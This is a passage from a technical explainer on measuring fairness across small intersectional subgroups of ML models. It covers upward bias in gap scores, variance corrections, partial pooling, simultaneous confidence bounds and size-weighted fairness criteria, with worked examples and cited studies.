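The population-weighted and group-weighted means are equal here because the groups are the same size. The normal approximation slightly understates the largest gap, which is 0.13 in an exact calculation. On average, the worst group scores about 67% and the best about 91%, a ratio of 0.74. If these were selection rates in hiring, a perfectly even process would appear to break the four-fifths rule.

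The mean of signed gaps is unbiased because chance errors that make some groups look worse offset those that make others look better. Taking absolute values counts both kinds of error as unfairness. Setting negative gaps to zero counts only the errors that make groups look worse, which produces half as much bias as taking absolute values. The maximum tends to select the group that chance made look worst. Even the signed mean can be wrong in any one sample, especially if the reference group is small, because an error in that group's rate shifts all 40 gaps by the same amount.

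Taking absolute values distorts the score less when the true gaps are large. When the true gap is two standard errors, 0.113 in this example, the absolute value of the estimated gap averages 0.114. The bias therefore mainly raises the scores of fair models, which makes them harder to tell apart from unfair ones. The maximum can be too high even when the true gaps are large. If ten groups of 50 share the worst true rate, the maximum is based on whichever group's observed rate is worst by chance, and it overstates the gap by roughly 0.1.

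### Which scores small groups inflate most

The chance error for a group of size n_g is typically proportional to 1/√n_g. The group-weighted mean counts every group's error equally, so the smallest groups add the most noise. The population-weighted mean multiplies each error by n_g, which makes the group's contribution proportional to √n_g, so a small group adds less noise than a large one. The maximum depends on the group with the largest error, which is usually a small one.

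For example, suppose an even model with an accuracy of 0.8 serves ten groups of 950 people. The analyst then adds ten groups of 50, who make up 5% of the enlarged sample. The expected scores, using absolute gaps for the means and the largest shortfall for the maximum, are:

| Score | Ten large groups | With ten small groups added |
|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Group-weighted mean | 0.010 | 0.028 |
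| Maximum | 0.020 | 0.087 |

The new groups raise the population-weighted mean by 17%, nearly triple the group-weighted mean, and more than quadruple the maximum. Weighting by size is therefore one way to reduce the effect of noise, but it also discounts real gaps in small groups. It doesn't help if every group is small, as in the 40-group example.

### Why the bias is so common

Lum and colleagues prove the upward bias for absolute gaps using Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex. Writing Y_g for a group's measured rate, μ_g for its true rate, and Ȳ and μ̄ for the averages over groups, the inequality gives

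E|Y_g − Ȳ| ≥ |E(Y_g − Ȳ)| = |μ_g − μ̄|.

On average, the absolute value of an unbiased estimate is at least as large as the true absolute gap. For example, if a true gap of zero is estimated as 0.05 half the time and −0.05 the other half, the absolute estimate averages 0.05. Averaging this inequality over the groups proves that any bias in the mean absolute gap is upward, and a similar argument covers the largest absolute gap.

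Some scores, such as the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, are harder to analyse mathematically, so the researchers used simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, with true performance levels evenly spaced from a lower limit to 0.9, and simulated each combination 1,000 times. All six scores they had collected were too high on average. The bias grew with the number of groups because the groups got smaller, from 1,000 people each to 33. This pattern depends on dividing people evenly, since an attribute with a few very unequal groups could produce more bias than one with many equal groups.

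Lum and colleagues warn that an inflated score can lead a developer to retrain a model to close a gap that doesn't exist. The retraining may lower the model's accuracy for every group.

### Comparing attributes with different numbers of groups

The bias also makes scores for different attributes not directly comparable. Suppose the 40 groups are language groups, and the analyst then divides the same 2,000 people into five regions of 400. For the same even model, the expected mean absolute gap drops from 0.045 to 0.016 and the expected largest gap from 0.12 to 0.02. An auditor who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that the model is far less fair by language than by region. The same problem arises when comparing a large hospital with a small one, or this year's audit with a smaller one from last year. It is less serious when comparing two models on the same people, because noise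 raises both scores.

To make such scores comparable, an analyst can estimate the noise floor, the score that a model that treats every group equally would get with the same groups and sample sizes. One way is to shuffle the group labels at random, as Wastvedt and colleagues did. The analyst can then check whether the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

Subtracting the noise floor from the score overcorrects when real gaps exist, because noise then adds less than the floor. Suppose every group in the 40-group example has a true gap of 0.057, half better than the reference and half worse. The measured mean absolute gap would average 0.066. Subtracting the floor of 0.045 leaves 0.021, well below the true value.

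### Correcting the variance

For one score, the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give an exact expression for the bias:

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_g²,

where σ_g is the standard error of group g's rate. The correction is to subtract an estimate of the second term, the average squared standard error. In the 40-group example, the measured variance averages 0.0032 and so does the squared standard error, which leaves the true value of zero.

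The correction dates to the statistician William Cochran's work in 1954, and researchers use it in meta-analysis to measure how much study results really differ. The corrected value can be negative in a given sample, and researchers then usually report zero. This brings back a small upward bias, about 0.0003 for the even model, or roughly a tenth of the original bias. The mean absolute gap and the maximum have no equally simple correction.

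An analyst also needs an interval around the estimate. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one with replacement, recalculates the score for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. This fails for summary scores because the measured rates are already more spread out than the true ones, and resampling from them adds a second round of noise. In the 40-group example, the true variance is 0, the measured variance averages 0.0032, and the variance in the bootstrap samples averages 0.0063. A single correction removes only about half of this excess.

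Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimate removes both rounds. For each group it subtracts

2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²

instead of Y*(1 − Y*)/n, where Y* is the group's rate in the bootstrap sample and n is its size. They tested all three versions on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, 1,000 times for each setting. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. Their true performance was either 0.8 everywhere or evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often each version's 95% interval contained the true variance.

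| Group sizes | True performance | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model performed equally well across groups, the first two versions of the confidence interval never included the true value of zero. They also did badly when the real differences between groups were very large. With the double correction, the interval included the true value close to 95% of the time when performance was unequal and slightly more than 95% of the time when it was equal.

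Lum and colleagues then applied the method to a model trained on the Adult income data, measuring variance between five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. American Indian and Eskimo people made up only 0.9% of the test data, or about 130 people, and the oldest age group made up only 0.1%, or about 15. Each group's true positive rate is calculated from only its high earners.

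Without correction, the intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but both intervals included zero after the double correction. This strengthens the earlier doubts about the rankings of seven models on Adult, although those rankings used different models and subgroups. The corrected intervals don't show that the model treats everyone equally, because a large gap could easily go undetected in a group of 15.

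### Partial pooling

The variance correction improves one score but doesn't improve the estimate for any particular group. Partial pooling does this by combining each group's measured rate with information from the other groups. It is a compromise between using each group's rate alone and giving all the groups the same average rate. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give a standard version called empirical Bayes:

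pooled rate = μ + w_g (Y_g − μ), where w_g = τ² / (τ² + σ_g²).

Here μ is the average rate and τ² is the true variance between groups. If a group's standard error is large compared with the real differences between groups, w_g is small and the estimate moves most of the way to the average. This is called shrinkage.

Suppose the 40 groups of 50 have an average accuracy of 0.80 and the variance of their measured rates is 0.0057. Subtracting the squared standard error of 0.0032, as in the variance correction, leaves τ² = 0.0025, so the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0032) = 0.44. For a group with a measured accuracy of 0.60, the pooled estimate is 0.80 − 0.44 × 0.20 = 0.71, so its gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09. If the group had 500 people, the weight would be 0.89 and the gap would shrink only to 0.18.

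When the variation among people is about the same in every group, the weight simplifies to n_g / (n_g + λ), where λ is the group size at which the group's own data and the average count equally. In this example, λ is 64. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across intersectional subgroups, uses this form. The version of the older James-Stein method that Herlihy and colleagues test moves every group the same proportion of the way to the average, regardless of the group's size.

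The empirical Bayes formula assumes that the true rates are roughly normally distributed around a common average and that a group's size is unrelated to its true rate. The second assumption is doubtful in fairness work. If small groups are worse served, the formula pulls their estimated rates towards an average that is too high for them.

### Scoring the pooled estimates

A summary score calculated directly from pooled rates has the opposite bias from the usual one. Pooling is designed to make the estimates accurate on average, and it does this by making them less spread out than the true rates. For the same example, the expected values are:

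| Rates used | Standard deviation | Mean absolute gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| Measured | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.16 |
| Pooled | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.07 |

A developer who wanted a model to look fair could therefore report the maximum of the pooled rates. A better method is to draw many plausible sets of rates that reflect the remaining uncertainty about every group, calculate the score for each set, and average the results. If the assumptions hold, these sets have the right spread, because the variance of the pooled rates (0.0011) plus the variance from the remaining uncertainty (0.0014) equals the true variance (0.0025).

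### Bayesian models for sparse groups

The average over all groups is often a poor guide to a particular intersectional subgroup. A model's results for women and for Black people are a better guide to its results for Black women than its overall results are. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use such information to deal with sparse data. In the Adult training data, the smallest group by sex has 9,216 people. Adding nationality reduces the smallest group to 963, and adding race reduces it to 5.

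Their preferred model, hierarchical logistic regression, predicts each subgroup's rate from separate effects for sex, race and other attributes. It lets each subgroup's log-odds differ from this prediction by a normally distributed amount, and estimates the typical size of these differences from the data. The estimate for a subgroup of five people stays close to the prediction, while the estimate for a subgroup of 5,000 depends mostly on its own data. The model assumes that attributes mostly act separately on the log-odds scale and that departures from this pattern have the same spread across subgroups.

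To test this, the researchers estimated two fairness scores from 1% of the data and compared them with estimates from the full data. The first score, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' probabilities of the same outcome. The second is the size-weighted maximum. The table shows the average error.

| Method | Adult, differential fairness | Adult, size-weighted maximum | COMPAS, differential fairness | COMPAS, size-weighted maximum |
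|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 2.11 | 0.028 | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Separate Bayesian estimates | 0.74 | 0.019 | 0.49 | 0.022 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.016 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.011 | 0.39 | 0.015 |

An error of 2.11 on a logarithmic scale means the ratio was wrong by a factor of about eight. The hierarchical model reduced this to a factor of 1.4, but ordinary Bayesian logistic regression did better in two of the four columns. The benchmark was the median of all the models' full-data estimates, so the methods were partly judged against each other's estimates.

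A Bayesian method doesn't automatically remove the upward bias. On partly simulated Adult data where the true differential fairness was known, the hierarchical model gave a range that included the true value, but the model that estimated each subgroup separately did not. This is probably because plausible rates drawn separately for each subgroup contain a second round of noise, as bootstrap samples do.

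Foulds and colleagues also found that a score calculated from each subgroup's average predicted rate was usually closer to the truth than the median score over many draws. This goes against the argument for averaging over plausible sets of rates, but that argument depends on the model getting the spread of the true rates right. An analyst could reasonably calculate the score both ways and report the difference.

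### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues reach a similar compromise without a Bayesian model. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate the measured rate for every subgroup.
2. Describe each subgroup by its race, age band and sex, by an indicator for that exact combination, and by averages of relevant facts such as previous hospital visits.
3. Fit a linear regression to the rates, giving more weight to those with smaller standard errors and adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients (a method called the lasso).
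4. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

With no penalty, the indicators for exact combinations reproduce the measured rates, while a very strong penalty gives every subgroup the same rate. At intermediate penalties, the regression explains as much as it can with effects that many subgroups share, and keeps a separate effect for one subgroup only if the data support it strongly enough.

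One test of the method used hospital records of patients with diabetes. The full set of nearly 74,000 admissions provided the true rates, and samples of 5,000 imitated a realistic evaluation. Dividing the patients by race, age and sex gave 32 subgroups. Nearly half of these had fewer than 25 people in a sample, and one had only six. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James-Stein were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than the measured rates, especially for small subgroups. Structured regression tended to do best for small subgroups. It also had the advantage of an established way to calculate confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still reliable.

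The intervals for the false negative rate were so wide that the researchers could not detect any variation between subgroups. They stress that the samples were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for everyone.

A second test shows that counting records instead of people can overstate the evidence. In data on speech recognition, 4,282 audio clips came from only 105 speakers, and clips from the same person tend to have similar error rates. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and sex interact, meaning that their separate effects did not fully explain the differences in error rates. That evidence disappeared when they averaged the clips by speaker. Standard errors should therefore be based on the number of people. The kidney study avoided this problem because it had one record per patient.

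### When shrinkage hides a real harm

Shrinkage lowers the average error over all groups, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group worse. Suppose the group of 50 with a measured accuracy of 0.60 also has a true accuracy of 0.60. If analysts repeated the test many times with the same weight, the pooled estimate would average 0.71, and the group's gap of 0.20 would look like 0.09. Under the model, the standard deviation between groups is 0.05, so a true accuracy of 0.60 is four standard deviations from the average and close to impossible.

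In the speech data, Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. Herlihy and colleagues' method moved both groups' rates towards the average, which made the disparity look smaller. The adjustment was larger when the analysis was by speaker because the groups were smaller. The adjusted figures may well be closer to the truth, but we can't confirm this from the data.

Models that build on separate attributes can miss effects that appear only when attributes combine. In Kearns and colleagues' example, a classifier rejected all black women although neither race nor sex had any effect on its own. A model with only separate effects would predict a 50% acceptance rate for every subgroup. All four subgroups are far from that prediction, so a modest amount of data would reveal the pattern. Such a pattern is easier to miss when one small subgroup among dozens is the only exception,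 because the model will probably treat its bad results as random variation.

An analyst can reduce the risk by publishing the measured rate and its interval beside the pooled estimate, and by collecting more data from any group where the measured rate and pooled estimate differ greatly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) prefers confidence intervals to Bayesian estimates, which it says may be more accurate but do not support the same statistical and ethical analysis.

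Recent research focuses more on how much to shrink estimates. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) adapts the amount of borrowing to the data, as an alternative to withholding test results for small groups of students. It applies the method to results from 78 countries, divided by immigration status into 234 groups of 2 to more than 30,000 students. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) found that smoothing gave better estimates and intervals than measured rates alone. It also argues that researchers should formally validate their choice of smoothing model, whereas earlier AI evaluations used cross-validation only to tune a preselected model. However, a method that performs well in validation on average over all groups can still be badly wrong about one small group.

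Clinical trials offer some evidence from outside AI. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that identical Phase III trials suggest shrunken estimates for patient subgroups can predict results better than standard ones. It also warns that people tend to over-interpret extreme subgroup results, which is also the main weakness of the maximum.

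### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Another approach keeps the measured gaps but gives them margins of error that account for the number of groups. If an analyst tests each of the 40 groups separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one false alarm for an even model is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%. To reduce this to 5%, the analyst must widen each group's margin from 1.64 standard errors to 3.02, or from 0.09 to 0.17. The analyst could then conclude that the model serves a group worse only if the group's measured accuracy was below 0.63.

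This calculation assumes separate groups of equal size. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a bootstrap method for groups that overlap and vary in size. For each resample, they calculate how far every group's gap moves from its original value, rescale these movements, and record the largest. The 95th percentile of the largest movements sets the margin for all the groups, so that with 95% probability every bound holds at once. The bootstrap works here because they use it to estimate how far the measured gaps are likely to be from the true ones, and don't use the inflated score in each resample as an estimate of the true score.

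Without the rescaling, the errors of the smallest groups would determine a single huge margin for every group. The rescaled margin is proportional to 1/√n_g for groups above a chosen share of the population, such as 1%. Below that share, halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide.

Simultaneous bounds on signed gaps also give bounds on all three summary scores. If every group's bounds hold, the true maximum is at least the largest lower bound and at most the largest upper bound. Each true mean lies between the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds, computed with the same weights. The range for the means is wider than necessary because the errors of 40 groups are very unlikely to all have the same sign.

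Cherian and Candès use these strict bounds mainly to certify that a model performs adequately for a group. To flag groups that the model may serve badly, they use a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of flags that are false. On the COMPAS data, they limited that share to 10% and looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above the average. They flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, they also flagged the younger ones, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

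The methods assume a random sample and become exact only as the sample grows. In simulations with 100 or 200 people, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time. The guarantee on false flags also requires a known reference rate and either groups that don't overlap or a yes-or-no outcome, although Cherian and Candès expect it to hold more widely.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates two purposes of testing gaps against a fixed tolerance. A formal finding of a violation needs strong protection against false accusations, while an early warning system should miss as few violations as possible. The paper's formal test can limit false findings across many groups if the groups don't overlap. Its early-warning tests allow more false alarms when a gap is right at the tolerance.

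### How small is too small?

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically convincing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these "resolution limits" for comparisons of how often groups get a favourable decision. A group of ten needs at least six rejections to count as significantly disadvantaged if the model rejects 30% of the population, and at least nine if it rejects half.

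If the model rejects 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for its higher rejection rate to be statistically significant. Thirty-five rejections out of 35 would happen by chance with probability 0.9³⁵ = 0.025, the usual limit for each side of a 5% test. A smaller group can't reach that limit even if the model rejects every member.

The test that Ferrara and colleagues propose uses a standard large-sample formula if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. The limits above are for one group at a time. With 40 groups, the evidence for each would have to be stronger to keep the overall number of false alarms down.

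To get past these limits, an analyst must either borrow information from other groups, which requires assumptions, or collect more data. In the 40-group example, reducing the simultaneous margin from 0.17 to 0.05 would take about 580 people per group instead of 50. For a true positive rate of 0.8, all 580 would need to have the outcome. If 4% of people have it, as in the kidney study, the analyst would need about 14,500 people in every group.

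## Should a group's gap count for less because the group is small?

An analyst who cannot find thousands of people in every group can instead let a small group's gap count for less. The best-known score that does this is the size-weighted maximum from Kearns and colleagues' *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. That paper is still the usual starting point for work on intersectional subgroups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls it seminal, and *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adapts its score to algorithms that sort people into clusters.

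### Share times gap

A classifier meets Kearns and colleagues' standard if, for every group on a list,

group's share of the population × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the user chooses. In their earlier example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, the product is zero for each race and each sex. Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so their product is 0.125. That is a very high score, because the product can never exceed 0.25. A group's gap from the overall rate equals its difference from everyone else multiplied by (1 − share), and share × (1 − share) is at most a quarter.

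With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule allows these gaps:

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap allowed | People affected, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1% | 1.00 (any gap at all) | 100 |

The last column is constant because share × gap × population is a number of people. If the group is worse off, this number is how many more of its members are rejected than would be at the overall rate. The rule limits how many people in any one group a model may disadvantage, and a group with fewer than 100 members cannot reach the limit.

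In the running example, model A's weighted gaps are 0.016, 0.0075 and 0.010, and model B's are 0.040, 0.015 and 0.006. The size-weighted maximum is 0.016 for A and 0.040 for B, so A is fairer by this measure, as it was by the population-weighted mean. In both models the largest group determines the score, although it has the smallest gap.

For missed cases, a group's weight is the share of the whole population who belong to the group and have the outcome. This makes the tolerance hard to choose when the outcome is rare. In the kidney study, 539 of the 67,901 patients were Black patients who developed kidney failure, which gives a weight of 0.008. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could miss all 539 and still pass.

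### What the weight does for estimation

Kearns and colleagues chose the weight for statistical reasons. They prove a uniform-convergence result, which means that the sample is a good guide to every group and every candidate classifier at once. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between any weighted gap in the sample and its true value is at most of the order of

√( [(d_H + d_G) log m + log(1/δ)] / m ).

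Here m is the number of people in the sample, and d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and the groups. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The formula does not include the size of the group.

A group with share α of the population has about αm people in a sample of m, so the chance error in its rate is proportional to 1/√(αm). Multiplying by α gives √α/√m, which is never more than 1/√m. In a sample of 10,000 people with a 50% acceptance rate, the standard error is 0.007 for a group that is half the population and 0.05 for one that is a hundredth. After weighting, the errors are 0.0035 and 0.0005.

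The small group's weighted error is seven times smaller than the large group's, so the weight more than cancels the small group's extra chance error. Weighting by √α would be enough, since it makes both errors 0.005. For a fixed list of groups, chance error therefore justifies some discount for small groups, but a much smaller one than Kearns and colleagues apply.

They also point out that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable group, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a group. Any workable rule has to ignore some very small groups and tolerate some small gaps. Their definition uses one number, γ, to control both.

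### The Auditor and the Learner

The weight also helps with computation. With many attributes there are too many subgroups to check individually, so an algorithm has to search for the worst. A weighted gap is a sum over the group's members, and each member contributes the same amount whoever else is in the group. Without the weight, the sum would have to be divided by the group's size, which changes with every person added. Kearns and colleagues use these fixed contributions to turn the search into an ordinary learning problem, roughly that of predicting the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. They prove that this problem is hard in the worst case under standard assumptions, but common learning algorithms often solve it in practice.

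Training is a game between a Learner, who chooses classifiers, and an Auditor, who looks for unfairness. In each round:

1. The Auditor finds the group whose weighted gap exceeds the tolerance by the most and puts a penalty of size C on it.
2. The Learner trains a classifier to minimise errors plus the penalties accumulated over earlier rounds, with some random noise added to the costs.

The noise stops the Learner from swinging between extremes. Diana and colleagues solved the same problem by making the regulator move gradually. As in their game, the final model picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. If this model is within ν of the game's equilibrium, no weighted gap exceeds γ by more than (1 + 2ν)/C. Kearns and colleagues also give a simpler version, where each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. It is guaranteed to converge only in the limit,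 but they used it successfully on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

### A lower standard for small groups

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues) objects that size weighting holds models to a lower standard for small groups and rewards developers for not collecting data about them.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) had already made the first objection with an example in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. A classifier accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The weighted gap is 0.175 if the minority is half the population, 0.063 if it is a tenth and 0.007 if it is a hundredth. In the last case the classifier passes at a tolerance of 0.01, although it accepts majority members eight times as often. Foulds and colleagues prefer differential fairness, their score based on the largest ratio between subgroups, because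 it does not depend on the minority's size.

They also trained classifiers on both scores. The table shows their results for COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, with the logarithm converted back to a ratio.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Size-weighted maximum | Largest ratio between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 70.0% | 0.062 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy and size-weighted maximum | 69.0% | 0.017 | 2.3 |
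| Accuracy and largest ratio | 68.6% | 0.015 | 1.2 |

The two fairness-trained classifiers are easy to compare because they have nearly the same accuracy and size-weighted maximum. Training on the weighted score removed most of the weighted unfairness but hardly changed the largest ratio. The results are less clear on the Adult income data, where the classifier trained on the ratio lost 2.8 points of accuracy and still had a largest ratio of 5.0. The one trained on the weighted score lost 0.4 points and had a largest ratio of 6.3. Extreme ratios in small subgroups are also partly noise, which inflates the largest ratio as it does any maximum.

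Another problem is that dividing the population more finely can make the weighted score smaller. Suppose women's acceptance rate is 0.20 below the overall rate and men's is 0.20 above it. Women are half the population, so their weighted gap is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. If an analyst divides each sex into ten equal subgroups by age and region, and every subgroup has the same rate as its sex, each subgroup has a weighted gap of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 and passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

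Lee and colleagues deal with this by taking the largest weighted gap over both the subgroups and the broader groups that contain them. Kearns and colleagues' method can do the same if the broader groups are on the list. This step is unnecessary for differential fairness, because Foulds and colleagues prove that merging subgroups cannot increase the largest ratio.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless defend the weight, because without it a tiny subgroup can keep the score high whatever the algorithm does. For example, a yes-or-no classifier either accepts or rejects the only member of a one-person group, so the group's acceptance rate is 0 or 1. If the overall rate is 0.4, the gap is at least 0.4, and training can't reduce it much while the overall rate stays the same. This is a good argument against an unweighted maximum over every observed subgroup, but a weaker one for discounting a group of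 500, whose acceptance rate can take almost any value.

### Rewards for not collecting data

The second objection is that developers who calculate each group's share from their own dataset have an incentive to keep fewer records from the group that does badly, since this lowers the score. In the running example, the group of 500 has a gap of 0.20 and a weighted gap of 0.010. If the developer keeps records for only 100 of its members, its share drops to 100/9,600 and its weighted gap to 0.002, even though the model treats everyone as before.

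A defender of size weighting can answer that shares should come from a census or a full list of customers, so that discarding records cannot change them. The uniform-convergence result assumes a random sample, so it would not cover a dataset that someone had thinned out selectively. Using a census or customer list does not help if the developer never records the attribute, because the group then can't be included in the calculation. All three summary scores have this weakness.

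An unweighted maximum gives developers a mixed incentive. Noise from smaller samples tends to raise the score, so a developer can lower it by collecting more data from a small group, but can lower it even more by leaving the group out.

Tomar notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it or the records are inconsistent. The reasons are often outside a developer's control. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), a study of practitioners, describes legal and social limits on collecting such data, and reports that some legal scholars want regulations to provide for its collection so that auditors can test for bias.

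Collecting more data is not always better for the people it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe social risks to individuals and communities, and question whether enough data and clever enough methods can overcome discrimination. They consider collecting data in ways that protect privacy and giving communities a part in governing it. These protections matter especially for small groups, since a person is easier to identify in a group of 50 than in one of 5,000. An incentive to collect data is therefore useful only if the rules also limit what developers may do with it.

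### One standard for every group, with confidence bounds

Himmelreich and colleagues propose holding every group to the same fixed standard and using confidence bounds to decide whether each group meets it. In the optimistic version, a model passes unless the data show that some group falls short. In the pessimistic version, a model passes only if the data show that every group meets the standard.

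Suppose the standard is an accuracy of 75%. The optimistic version fails a group if its upper bound is below 75%, and the pessimistic version fails it if its lower bound is. With 95% confidence in each bound, the results are:

| Measured accuracy | People in the group | Lower and upper bounds | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 50 | 57%, 79% | Pass | Fail |
| 68% | 500 | 65%, 71% | Fail | Fail |
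| 80% | 50 | 71%, 89% | Pass | Fail |
| 80% | 500 | 77%, 83% | Pass | Pass |

The optimistic version keeps a milder form of both problems. A group with a measured accuracy of 68% passes if it has 50 people and fails if it has 500, so a developer who suspects a problem has a reason not to collect more data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) places the most extreme cases, groups too small for any result to count as evidence, in a "no-power zone".

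The pessimistic version reverses the incentive, because a developer with a good model can pass only by collecting enough data to show that it is good. However, good models can fail for lack of data. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% would get ten out of ten people right 5.6% of the time, so at 95% confidence a group of ten cannot pass even with a perfect record. If the true accuracy is 80%, a group needs about 400 people to have an 80% chance of passing. For 40 such groups to have an 80% chance of all passing, each needs about 1,100 people.

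In the optimistic version, each extra group tested adds another chance of wrongly flagging a group, so the analyst must widen the bounds, as in the earlier calculation for 40 groups. The pessimistic version needs no such correction, because a model with one substandard group can pass only if that group passes by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other groups there are.

Under the pessimistic rule, a developer who can't collect enough data must either withdraw the model or remove the group from the list. Withdrawing the model may hurt the group if the replacement is worse, and removing the group from the list takes away its protection. A fixed standard also permits gaps between groups that meet it. Given enough data, two groups with accuracies of 76% and 99% would both pass. An auditor who cares about equality could apply the same bounds to gaps instead.

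The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic versions depends on who should have the burden of proof. The optimistic version suits an accusation of discrimination, because the accuser normally has to provide evidence. When a medical device needs approval, the manufacturer normally has to provide it, so the pessimistic version is more suitable.

### Weighting by the square root of group share

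Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, study a family of weights that includes milder discounts:

max over groups of share^k × |group's average loss − overall average loss|.

With k = 1 this is a size-weighted maximum, and with k = 0 every group counts equally. With k = 1/2, the weight is the square root of the group's share. If the score is limited to 0.01, the largest gaps allowed are:

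| Group's share | k = 1 | k = 1/2 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1% | Any | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | Any | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The square root is the discount that cancels chance error for a fixed list of groups, as calculated above. With this discount, models A and B in the running example both score 0.045. A's score comes from its smallest group and B's from its largest.

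Khani and colleagues prove that if every possible set of people counts as a group, nobody can reliably estimate the equally weighted score from a finite sample. The proof starts with a population in which the score is below 0.5. It then adds two kinds of people, one with a loss of 0 and one with a loss of 1, who are so rare that the sample probably contains neither. The average loss is between 0 and 1, so at least one kind differs from it by 0.5 or more. This raises the true score to at least 0.5, but the sample will probably look the same as before.

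This result does not rule out equal weights in an ordinary audit, because it relies on groups that no one listed in advance. An auditor usually has a fixed list, such as 40 combinations of race and age. Foulds and colleagues prove a convergence result that uses no size weight, where the error for each group depends on how many people from that group are in the sample. An auditor can therefore weight groups equally if the sample includes enough people from the smallest group on the list.

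Khani and colleagues show that, for any k above zero, the score can be estimated even over all possible groups. The sample size that guarantees an error below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε^(2 + 2/k). Halving this bound requires 16 times as many people with k = 1 and 64 times as many with k = 1/2, so discounting small groups less requires much more data in this setting.

The all-groups version is quick to calculate because the worst group always consists of the people with the highest losses or the people with the lowest. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of demographic fairness when each decision is either right or wrong. With an error rate of 20% and k = 1/2, the worst group is everyone the model got wrong, so the score is √0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.36 whether the errors are spread evenly across races or all fall on one race.

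Khani and colleagues therefore offer a second version restricted to groups defined by sensitive attributes. They penalise the population-weighted variance of those groups' average losses. The square root of this variance is never less than the square-root-weighted maximum. On four datasets, the penalty roughly halved the variance while raising the average loss by 1% to 2%. On COMPAS, the difference in false negative rates between black and white defendants shrank from 0.30 to 0.10, and accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.1%. Both groups are large, so this comparison is not evidence that the method helps small ones.

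### Limiting how many people face a large gap

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, criticise size weighting because it allows extreme unfairness to tiny groups. But they doubt that a decision-maker should sacrifice accuracy to guarantee fairness for every tiny group. Their alternative, probabilistic unfairness, limits the share of people who face a large disparity. A classifier meets the (ε, δ) standard if the probability of a disparity above ε is at most δ. The main definition draws two people at random and measures disparity using the logarithm of the ratio between their groups' rates. A simpler version compares the rate for each person's group with the overall rate.

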